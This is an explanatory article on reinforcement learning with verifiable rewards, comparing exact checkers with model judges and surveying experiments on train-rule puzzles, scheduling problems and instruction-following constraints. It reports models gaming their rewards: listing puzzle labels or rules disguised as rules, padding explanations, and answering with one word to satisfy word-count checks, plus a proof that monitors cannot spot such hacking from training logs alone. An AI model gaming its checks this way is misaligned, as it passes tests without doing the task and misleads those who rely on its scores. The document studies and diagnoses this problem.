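# Why exact checkers can give rewards that generalize worse than fallible judges

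## How checkers and judges turn answers into training rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it answer the same question many times, scoring each answer with an automatic correctness check, and making the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

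The score can come from an exact checker or from a judge. An exact checker is a deterministic program, such as a script that compares the final number with an answer key, a set of unit tests that runs the model's code, or a rule that counts the words in a reply. A judge is a second model that grades the answer, often against an answer key or a rubric (a written list of criteria), and sometimes grades it wrongly. Where an exact checker exists, training with it often works better than training with a judge. But in some experiments, models have learned to score well on an exact check while doing badly at the task it was meant to measure, and in some, training with a judge has worked better.

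### Why developers adopted exact checks

Before RLVR, a language model's reward usually came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model only approximates human preference, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce outputs that score highly without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, introduced the name RLVR and replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that gives 10 points if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that a program could check. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training raised its R1-Zero model's score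 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was rewarded only for a correct final result and for placing its reasoning between the required tags.

DeepSeek's developers said they kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen such models hacked in large-scale training and because retraining them was expensive. They did use reward models for general requests, where no program could score helpfulness. They limited these models to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage because more steps risked hacking.

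Many people concluded that exact rewards are hard to game. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that says reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) says only that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". *Tulu 3* gave an early sign that this condition matters. Loosening the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point usually lowered its average score across all tests, an effect the paper calls overoptimization.

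### One training step

Most of the experiments in this field use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, with a learned reward model as the scorer. The algorithm itself works the same way whether the numbers come from a program or from a judge. One step runs as follows:

1. Take a prompt, for example a mathematics problem.
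2. Sample a group of answers, called rollouts, from the current model.
3. Score each rollout with the checker or the judge.
4. Compare each score with the rest of its group, then adjust the model so that above-average rollouts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which makes 512 scored answers, and ran for 10,400 steps.

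The comparison in the last step produces a number called the advantage. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group. When the score arrives only at the end, every token in the rollout (every word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. A rollout with a bad step in the middle and a correct last line therefore has its bad step reinforced along with everything else. Two brakes usually limit the adjustment. A clipping rule caps the gain from changing the probability of any one token in a single update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

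Suppose a group has eight rollouts, two of them right, and the scorer gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The table shows the advantages when the scorer makes no mistakes and when it makes one.

| Verdicts | Passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right answers pass | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong answer passes as well | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
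| One of the right answers fails | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

When the scorer accepts a wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29. The update then reinforces it as strongly as the two right answers, whose advantage has dropped from +1.73, so a third of the group's upward push goes to a wrong answer. When the scorer instead rejects a right answer, that answer gets a mild push downward and the other right answer gets a larger push upward. In this group, the wrongly accepted answer misleads the model more than the wrongly rejected one.

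Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a general formula for the advantage. If a share p of the answers pass, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one −√(p/(1−p)). Rare passes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore count heavily. Mroueh also proved, for an idealized version of the algorithm without clipping, that repeated training settles at a higher probability of success than the reference model's, where success means only a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi point out that this result holds for any pass/fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

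If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often even with a perfectly correct checker, because it results from tied scores.

### Two meanings of "exact"

People who call a checker exact may mean that it applies its rule without error, or that the rule captures the intended reward, which is the score an output would get if the designer's whole aim could be measured. A program can easily have one property without the other. A script that compares text makes no errors in matching strings, but it will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Lean, a system in which a small program called the kernel checks mathematical proofs line by line, is far more rigorous but has the same limit. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether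 that statement expresses the problem someone meant to pose.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two properties. The task was to explain the decisions of an authorization policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features of the request. The policy covers only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision. The researchers could therefore compute the intended reward, which was whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several different rewards and tracked the intended one throughout.

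Training directly on the intended reward raised the model's score on policies not seen in training from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One substitute reward checked only whether the explanation contained the right decision word, "allow" or "block". It made no mistakes about the word, but when two explanations differed in quality, it scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time (counting ties as half), no better than chance. In 137 of the 150 training steps with this reward, the rollouts tied, so there was no learning signal, and the model finished at 0.714.

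Another substitute was just as deterministic but did more damage. It measured whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but deducted nothing for superfluous ones, so the model learned to cite more features than it needed. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The program's score reached 0.940 while the intended reward fell to 0.667.

The researchers also used a language model as judge, in place of the program, to identify which features an explanation cited. Training with this judge did no worse than training on the intended reward. The judge made some mistakes, but it was applying the right rule, whereas the decision-word check applied the wrong rule without error. The result comes from small models and one unusual task, and although padding did damage in every repeat run, the amount varied a good deal.

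### Kinds of error

A false positive is a reward for an output that should fail, and a false negative is the rejection of one that should pass. Which outputs should pass depends on what the designer wanted. Passing a correct final number reached through invalid reasoning is proper if the designer wanted only the correct number, but it is a false positive if the designer also wanted sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi therefore separate errors in the verdicts from errors in the specification, such as a badly written rubric, and note that a better judge fixes only the verdicts.

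Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, whereas language model judges also tend to accept wrong ones. In one survey's comparison on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. However, checkers that test a proxy for the real goal also accept too many wrong answers.

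What triggers a scorer's errors matters more than how often they occur. The distinctions used here come from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately added errors to a checker for sums with decimals.

- A random error does not depend on anything in the output except whether it is right. Example: the checker rejects one correct answer in five, chosen by chance.
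- A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the output. Example: the checker rejects correct answers that contain a particular piece of mathematical typesetting.
- An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the model can learn to produce. Example: the checker accepts any output that contains the word "Certainly".

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training because the model cannot influence them, but the rate of a systematic error can change as the model learns to avoid or produce whatever triggers it. The scorer's accuracy measured before training may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy later.

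*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the reward during training with the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-4o. The two diverged when a judge trained specifically for the job supplied the reward, which is the main worry about judges. They kept agreeing when a rule-based checker supplied it.

### What "generalize worse" can mean

The experiments measure three different failures under this description.

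A model may score lower on new problems than on the ones it trained on, even when both are of the same kind, such as competition questions. This is ordinary overfitting. A regularizer is anything in training that reduces overfitting.

A model may also fail when the task or its constraints change. It might learn to obey the length and formatting rules that its checker tests, but ignore new kinds of instructions. Its scores on the familiar test can keep rising while this happens. In *Tulu 3*, training on each kind of checked task improved results on the matching test but did not always raise the average across all tests.

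Finally, a model may reach right answers without valid reasoning. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists this among the common failures of reasoning models and attributes it to rewards based only on the outcome. Tests that grade only final answers can't detect this fault, so a model that has it can still appear sound on new problems.

### Three explanations for a judge's advantage

If a judge makes more mistakes than a checker but still trains a better model, something must make up for them. There are three possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

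The judge may cover more of what the designer wants, including properties that no program can test, such as whether an argument is sound or whether an answer fits the sense of an instruction. *PRIME* (2026) offers a small example. It used the same judge in two training runs, checking only the final answer in one and the reasoning as well in the other. The average score over seven tests was 43.15 with the answer-only check and 47.07 with the wider check, although the score on one of the seven, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, was nearly ten points lower with the wider check. If coverage explains the judge's advantage, a judge that looks only at what the checker tests should lose it, and a checker extended to the missing properties should catch up.

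The judge may instead give finer scores. Bista gives an example of four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the half-right answer gets an advantage of −0.30 and the wrong one −1.51. Under a pass/fail check that failed both, each would get −1, so training would not favour the better attempt. Finer scores also break ties. If finer scores explain the judge's benefit, rounding its grades to pass or fail should remove it.

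Or the judge's random errors may act as a regularizer. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, is a standard defence against overfitting. By analogy, a model trained on an unreliable reward might fit the quirks of its training problems less closely. This is the only one of the three explanations in which the errors themselves help. It is also the easiest to test, because anyone with an exact checker can add random errors to it and see whether scores on new problems go up.

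## Logic puzzles: models that list the answers instead of finding the rule

Logic puzzles are a good test of whether a judge's advantage comes from covering more of what the designer wants, because a program can also check the property the first checker misses. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that a model can pass either by finding a rule or by copying out the answers, and built a second checker that tells the two apart.

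### The train puzzle

Each puzzle describes some trains by the properties of their cars, such as colour and length, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that separates the two kinds, in the logic programming language Prolog. In a very small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine rule is that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car:

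`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

A model can also write this:

`eastbound(train0).`

The second output only repeats a label from the prompt, so unlike the rule, it would give no answer for a third train.

The ordinary checker tests only the labels. It runs the output with the facts about the trains and checks that every eastbound train comes out as eastbound and no westbound train does. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so a list that leaves out train1 still correctly labels it as not eastbound, and both outputs pass.

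The instructions do not allow a model to list the answers. The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) generated automatically in *SLR*. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, written as a conclusion followed by conditions, but the label checker does not enforce the form or the length. *SLR* called its checker "a perfect symbolic judge", and it does run any rule without error. But it also accepts a list of answers, and a model can exploit this error by learning to produce such a list for any puzzle.

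The labels are in the prompt, so the model can list the answers without having seen the puzzle before. This is closer to writing a program that only returns the expected output for each unit test than to recalling memorized answers to well-known mathematics problems.

### Renaming the objects

A program cannot detect shortcuts by comparing the output with one reference rule, because the same rule can take many forms. Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, changes the puzzle instead. "Isomorphic" means that the two versions have the same structure. The test works as follows:

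1. Give the model the puzzle once and keep its output.
2. Run the output against the original facts, as the label checker does.
3. Make a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. Each car keeps its colour and other properties and still belongs to the same train.
4. Run the same output, unchanged, against the copy.

An output that passes step 2 and fails step 4 counts as a shortcut.

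| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it carries a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail |
| A train is eastbound if it includes car0 | Pass | Fail |

The last row is a list of answers written in the form of a rule. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, produced one by naming a particular car from each eastbound train and joining the names with "or". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have led models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler possibility is that the prompt required a rule with conditions and the model supplied something in that form.

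The test needs only the model's final output, so it works on closed models, but it misses some shortcuts. Renaming doesn't change the colours or lengths, so a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its own combination of properties would pass both checks. Catching such a rule would require testing it on new trains or limiting its length.

### Which models used the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave 14 models one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table gives results for six of them. The last column adds the genuine rules and the shortcuts, which gives the score each model would have had on the hard tier if only the labels had counted.

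| Model | Shortcuts (basic / easy / medium / hard) | Total | Genuine rules, hard tier | Correct labels, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 / 0 / 3 / 1 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 / 1 / 23 / 59 | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 / 0 / 14 / 18 | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 / 37 / 147 / 184 | 368 | 3% | 77% |
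| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 / 1 / 3 / 7 | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

(For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 shortcuts, but its counts for the four tiers add up to 83.)

A label checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, well above GPT-5 on the hard puzzles, although nano found a real rule for only 3% of them. Nano also accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the survey, so the overall rise in shortcuts with difficulty comes largely from this one model. GPT-5 mini also takes more shortcuts on harder puzzles, but the increase is smaller.

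As GPT-5 mini's effort (how much it reasons before answering) increased, it took more shortcuts. But it also found genuine rules for more of the hard puzzles, rising from 8% to 44% of them.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. GPT-4o and the other models they list as trained without it took no shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hard puzzles. Failing to find a rule is evidently not enough to make a model list the labels.

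However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has not published the training histories of its models, and the paper marks them as presumed. The open models listed as having no RLVR are three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's own report, says that the reasoning versions were trained with GRPO, using mathematics, code and visual problems in one stage and judge-scored rubrics in another. It says this training followed the recipe in *Magistral* (2025), which scores mathematics with a rule-based answer matcher and code with 20 unit tests. If Helff and colleagues tested the reasoning versions, those models belong in the RLVR group. If they tested the ordinary versions, the models are not the reasoning models that the paper describes. Also, about half of the Ministral outputs were not valid Prolog.

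The two Olmo models make a better comparison because their developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data and methods. VentureBeat reported that Olmo 3.1 is Olmo 3 32B after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, with further passes over the same prompts. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, and Olmo 3.1 took 13. The number is small and comes from a single attempt at each puzzle, but the increase is hard to attribute to a difference in data.

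The prompts contained no train puzzles. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 105,000 prompts, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. A language model judge scored responses to the chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, and exact checkers scored the rest. If the longer training did cause the 13 shortcuts, the habit of taking shortcuts must have carried over from other tasks.

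### Training against each checker

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on the train puzzles. This 7-billion-parameter model comes from the stage of Ai2's training process just before reinforcement learning. The two runs differed only in the reward, which came from the label checker for one copy and the isomorphic checker for the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the researchers scored the outputs with both checkers throughout.

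In the label-checker run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed close to zero.

GRPO scores each rollout relative to others for the same puzzle, which helps explain why hard puzzles encourage the shortcut. Suppose none of eight rollouts finds the rule, but one lists the labels. Under the label checker, the list is the only answer that passes, so it is the only one reinforced. Under the isomorphic checker, all eight fail and receive the same reward, so the list isn't reinforced. Ai2's version of GRPO also omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which leaves one less constraint on learning the shortcut.

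Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when wrong answers take up a growing share of the accepted ones. They assume a fixed checker that never rejects a right answer, and training in smooth steps without sampling noise. Let G stand for right answers, H for wrong answers that pass, and N for rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that answers of that kind become more likely, and let q be the wrong answers' share of all accepted ones. That share grows when

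$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The left-hand product is positive when changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrong-but-accepted answers over right ones. When it is negative, it holds the shortcut back. The term with q is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so a shortcut that has become common tends to become more common.

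The share of wrong answers can grow even if the number of right ones doesn't fall. Something like this happened in the train experiment, where the score for genuine rules levelled off but did not collapse. The run would have looked like steady progress on a plot of the label reward alone.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, even if that record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, because the record would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. Detection requires separate information about correctness, which the isomorphic checker provided in the train experiment. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for loopholes by probing the checker before training starts.

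The controlled run is much better evidence of cause than the survey, though it covers one small model and one family of puzzles, and the paper describes only a single run with each checker. It also isn't evidence in favour of judges, because it didn't test any. The remedy was another deterministic program that tested more of what the designers wanted. That fits the coverage explanation, and the extra coverage here didn't require a fallible scorer.

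### Right totals without the right steps

Adding coverage may still leave part of the reasoning unchecked. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems where a program can check both the final number and the selection behind it.

In activity scheduling, the model sees a table of activities with start and finish times and must choose as many as possible without any overlap. A standard method that always finds the best schedule is to sort the activities by finish time, then take each one that does not clash with those already chosen. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model sees a column of numbers and must pick the longest set of rows whose values rise from top to bottom. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is rows 3, 4 and 5, with a length of 3. Every puzzle had exactly one best solution, and the test puzzles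 had different lengths from the training puzzles.

The researchers compared five rewards, all of them exact:

- **Answer only:** 1 if the final number is right.
- **Answer and format:** 0.9 for the right number and 0.1 for showing reasoning in the required layout. They used this only for the subsequence problem.
- **Exact list:** 1 if the chosen rows match the solution exactly.
- **Partial list:** the share of the solution that the model gets right before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length. If the solution is 5, 2, 4, the answer 5, 2, 3 earns 0.67 and the answer 5, 2 earns 0.57.
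- **Sorting:** 1 if the model sorts all the activities correctly by finish time. This applied only to scheduling.

They then sampled 256 answers to each test puzzle and took the most common one. For scheduling, the share of puzzles that it got right was as follows:

| Reward used in training | Right number | Right list |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Answer only | 0.68 | 0.34 |
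| Exact list | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Partial list | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Answer-only training taught the model something about scheduling, since its lists improved along with its numbers. But the model often gave the right number without the right schedule, and checking the list removed most of the difference between number accuracy and schedule accuracy.

On the subsequence problem, answer-only training improved the model's score on the number, but its lists stayed poor. Within a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. The format bonus kept responses long but did not improve the lists. Nearly all of these responses contained Python code, compared with 35% for the original model, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Rewarding the list raised the share of correct lists from about 0.08 to 0.42 with the exact version of the reward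 and 0.40 with the partial-credit version.

Alam and Rastogi conclude that answer-only training on this problem had taught the model superficial heuristics. As further evidence, they tried to predict its numerical answers from simple features of each column, such as how often the values rise and the result of a quick greedy guess. The features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the original model's. This is weaker evidence than the poor lists, because the same features probably predict the correct length fairly well, so the answers of a model that solved every puzzle properly could be just as predictable.

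The two list rewards check the same property, but only one gives partial credit, so comparing them is also a small test of finer scores. Partial credit made almost no difference to the lists on either problem. But on the subsequence problem, it raised the score for the number from 0.63 with the exact list reward to 0.70.

Even the models trained on lists did not reliably follow the method they appeared to use. Their scheduling answers often opened with what looked like a sorted list of activities, but the full list was in the right order only about 2% of the time, so the final schedule could not have depended on that list.

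Rewarding the sorting step directly cut accuracy to nearly zero, because the model submitted the sorted list as its schedule and ignored the overlaps. The model recovered when the researchers switched to the answer-only reward after 10 updates. When they switched after 30, it could no longer improve, even on the puzzles it was training on.

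## Instruction following: learning the checked formats and little else

The logic puzzles had right answers that a better program could check, but most requests to a chatbot don't. A program can't tell whether a recipe is good, but it can count the words, look for a required keyword or reject any answer that contains a comma. Developers use such checks to test how well models follow instructions and to train them, although the checks don't cover most of what the user asked for.

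### Constraints that code can check

A prompt of this kind combines a request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", with one or more constraints, such as "use no commas" or "mention coffee at least three times". A short function tests each constraint and returns 1 or 0. A common reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here n is the number of constraints and vᵢ is the result for constraint i. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is a recipe.

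IFEval, a standard benchmark from 2023, checks whether responses satisfy 25 types of constraint, and *Tulu 3* used similar checks as a training reward. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also follow unfamiliar constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks, attached to 300 unreleased requests from real users. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response.

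Scores were much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, and the final Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters dropped from 82.4 to 28.9. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to IFEval's constraints, but some of it must come from the new test's difficulty, since they deliberately chose hard constraints.

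Their experiment with number ranges gives cleaner evidence, because only the numbers change. A model trained on limits outside the tested range, such as maximums of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better.

Training on more varied constraints also helped. The researchers wrote 29 new types, combined them with IFEval's, and put several in each prompt. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The last column is AlpacaEval 2, which measures general helpfulness by having a judge compare answers.

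| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Trained on varied constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Same, with a reward model's score added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on varied constraints did generalize, because it improved performance on IFBench, whose constraints never appeared in training. But general helpfulness fell by more than a third. Adding a learned reward model recovered most of that loss and erased most of the gain on IFBench.

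Scores on IFBench have since risen substantially. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.6 on IFEval and 68.7 on IFBench for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but 91.1 and 44.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the drop from IFEval to IFBench varies widely between models. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. These scores measure only whether responses meet the constraints.

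### Correct formats without answers

A model can score high on IFBench while giving very poor answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three strong judges rate how well recent models answered the requests. Models that met more of the constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00.

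To test whether the reward causes this, the researchers trained five versions of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with constraints checked by code. The average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

In one test prompt, the user asks what a piece of Python code does and says that no word may appear more than five times. Before training, the model explained in three sentences that the code builds a configuration class from another function's parameters. That answer met the constraint and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

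GRPO can favour the one-word answer even though the full explanation can pass, because short answers have fewer chances to break the rule. Suppose a group has six full explanations and two one-word answers. Three of the explanations fail because they use "the" a sixth time, and the other five answers pass. Each passing answer then has an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one −1.29. The explanations average −0.26, so on balance the update discourages explaining and encourages one-word answers.

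Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model went from failing the constraints to passing them. Some of that drop could come from constraints that conflict with the request, since it is hard to write a good recipe without using any word twice. But quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so newly obeying them does not explain the whole decline.

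The quality ratings come from language models, which may undervalue short answers, but the shortening is easy to measure. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. When prompted to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution without using any word more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received full reward.

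The training also did little for other kinds of instructions. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on ComplexBench, which scores four kinds of requirement separately. Scores for format, the kind closest to the training constraints, rose in four of the five models, but scores for word use, meaning and usefulness fell in all five.

Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality also prevented most of the useful learning. The IFBench score rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with a rise to 41.4 under the usual weak penalty.

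### Code, a judge or both

If the problem is that the reward ignores most of the task, a judge should help by checking more of it. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 22,000 instructions that averaged 6.2 constraints each. Python code checked the hard constraints (length, format and keywords), and a judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, checked the soft ones, such as style and content. The reward averaged two pass/fail scores, one for meeting all the hard constraints and one for meeting all the soft ones.

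They then removed parts of this reward in separate runs, all starting from a version of Tulu 3 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several conversation turns, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, including soft ones.

| What the reward checked | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no such training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
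| Hard constraints by code, soft by judge (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Hard and soft constraints by judge ("w/o code*") | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Soft constraints only, by judge ("w/o code") | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Hard constraints only, by code ("w/o LLM") | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The code-only run left the soft constraints in the prompts but gave no reward for meeting them, though they made up about 78% of all the constraints. The model's CFBench score fell below where it had started. Rewarding the soft constraints as well added 13 points on CFBench, a gain that comes from covering more of the constraints.

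Nothing in the comparison suggests that the judge's errors helped. When the judge replaced the code on hard constraints, coverage stayed the same and all three scores fell by 2 to 3 points. In a separate test where the worse of two answers broke only hard constraints, the judge picked the better answer 31.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for code. (A tie presumably counted as a miss.) The judge's many errors on hard constraints therefore lowered the scores only modestly. Errors on soft constraints could do more harm. Replacing QwQ-32B with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, cut the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9.

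*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also found that exact checks work better when they cover everything the test measures. Training on checklists scored by imperfect judges substantially improved IFEval scores, but training with a rule-based checker that used the true constraints gave the highest score, 88.92.

Coverage alone does not explain one result in the VerIF table. IFEval contains only constraints that code can check, yet the code-only model scored slightly lower on it than the model rewarded only for soft constraints. Peng and colleagues report that the code-only reward grew little during training, and suggest that the code-checked constraints were difficult to meet. The all-or-nothing scoring would have made this worse by leaving more groups tied at zero. The code-only run may therefore understate how well exact checks can work.

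However, training on soft constraints did improve format following, raising the IFEval score from 68.4 to 76.2 even though the training didn't reward it. *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect after 50 steps of training on expert-written rubrics, with eight of IFEval's nine groups of constraints staying level or improving.

### A replication with a different result

Zeng and colleagues used the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained four models on hard constraints alone, soft constraints alone, or a mixture. Code checked the hard constraints, and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, hard-only training beat soft-only training for every model, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. It also improved CFBench scores, which the code-only run in VerIF had lowered.

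A difference in the prompts may explain this. The prompts in VerIF's code-only run included soft constraints that the model could ignore without losing reward. Zeng and colleagues' hard-only set had no soft constraints, so training on it didn't teach the model to disregard part of an instruction.

They also say that hard-only training consistently outperforms the mixture, but their own results don't support this. Hard-only training had the higher average for two of the four models and the mixture for the other two, even though three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours hard-only training. On CFBench, the mixture did better for two models and tied for the other two.

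Their criticism of the judge is better supported. Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the answers that broke a prompt's soft constraints when it checked all the constraints together, but 54.7% when it checked them one at a time. The researchers then allowed at most one soft constraint per prompt and removed prompts on which the model never earned a reward in a trial run. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57 on CFBench, compared with 49 after hard-only training and 51 after the original mixture. Because they made both changes together, the gain may not come entirely from better judging.

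### Putting the request back into the reward

A poor judge can still stop a model from abandoning the request. Goldstein and colleagues built a training set that asks for documents on given topics. Code checks the formats, and a judge checks whether each section covers the required content. The judge accepted 45 of 78 answers that people had marked as failing. But the model's answers did not collapse in length when it was trained with this judge, probably because a one-word answer fails even a lenient check of its content.

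Scores on other tests changed only slightly. AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written rubrics, rose by 0.9 points, whereas training on code-checked constraints alone had lowered it by 1.8. IFBench rose by 0.8 points with the judged content and by 16.0 without it. The two training sets also contained different requests, and asking for whole documents encourages longer answers. However, answer length also did not fall in a version with shorter, IFEval-style prompts.

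A reward can take the request into account without using a judge. Yoon and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to calculate how probable each answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. For example, "Config" is an improbable answer to a request to explain a function. Their method, CALIF, adds a small bonus if an answer meets at least one constraint and its probability falls between those of two reference answers. The starting model wrote one reference answer with the constraints and the other without them. Answers with probabilities above that range get no reward at all. Across the five models, the average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality stayed about level, at 4.59.

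The upper limit matters because probability is also a proxy that a model can exploit. When the researchers simply rewarded more probable answers, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and answer quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the constraint checks alone.

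## Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

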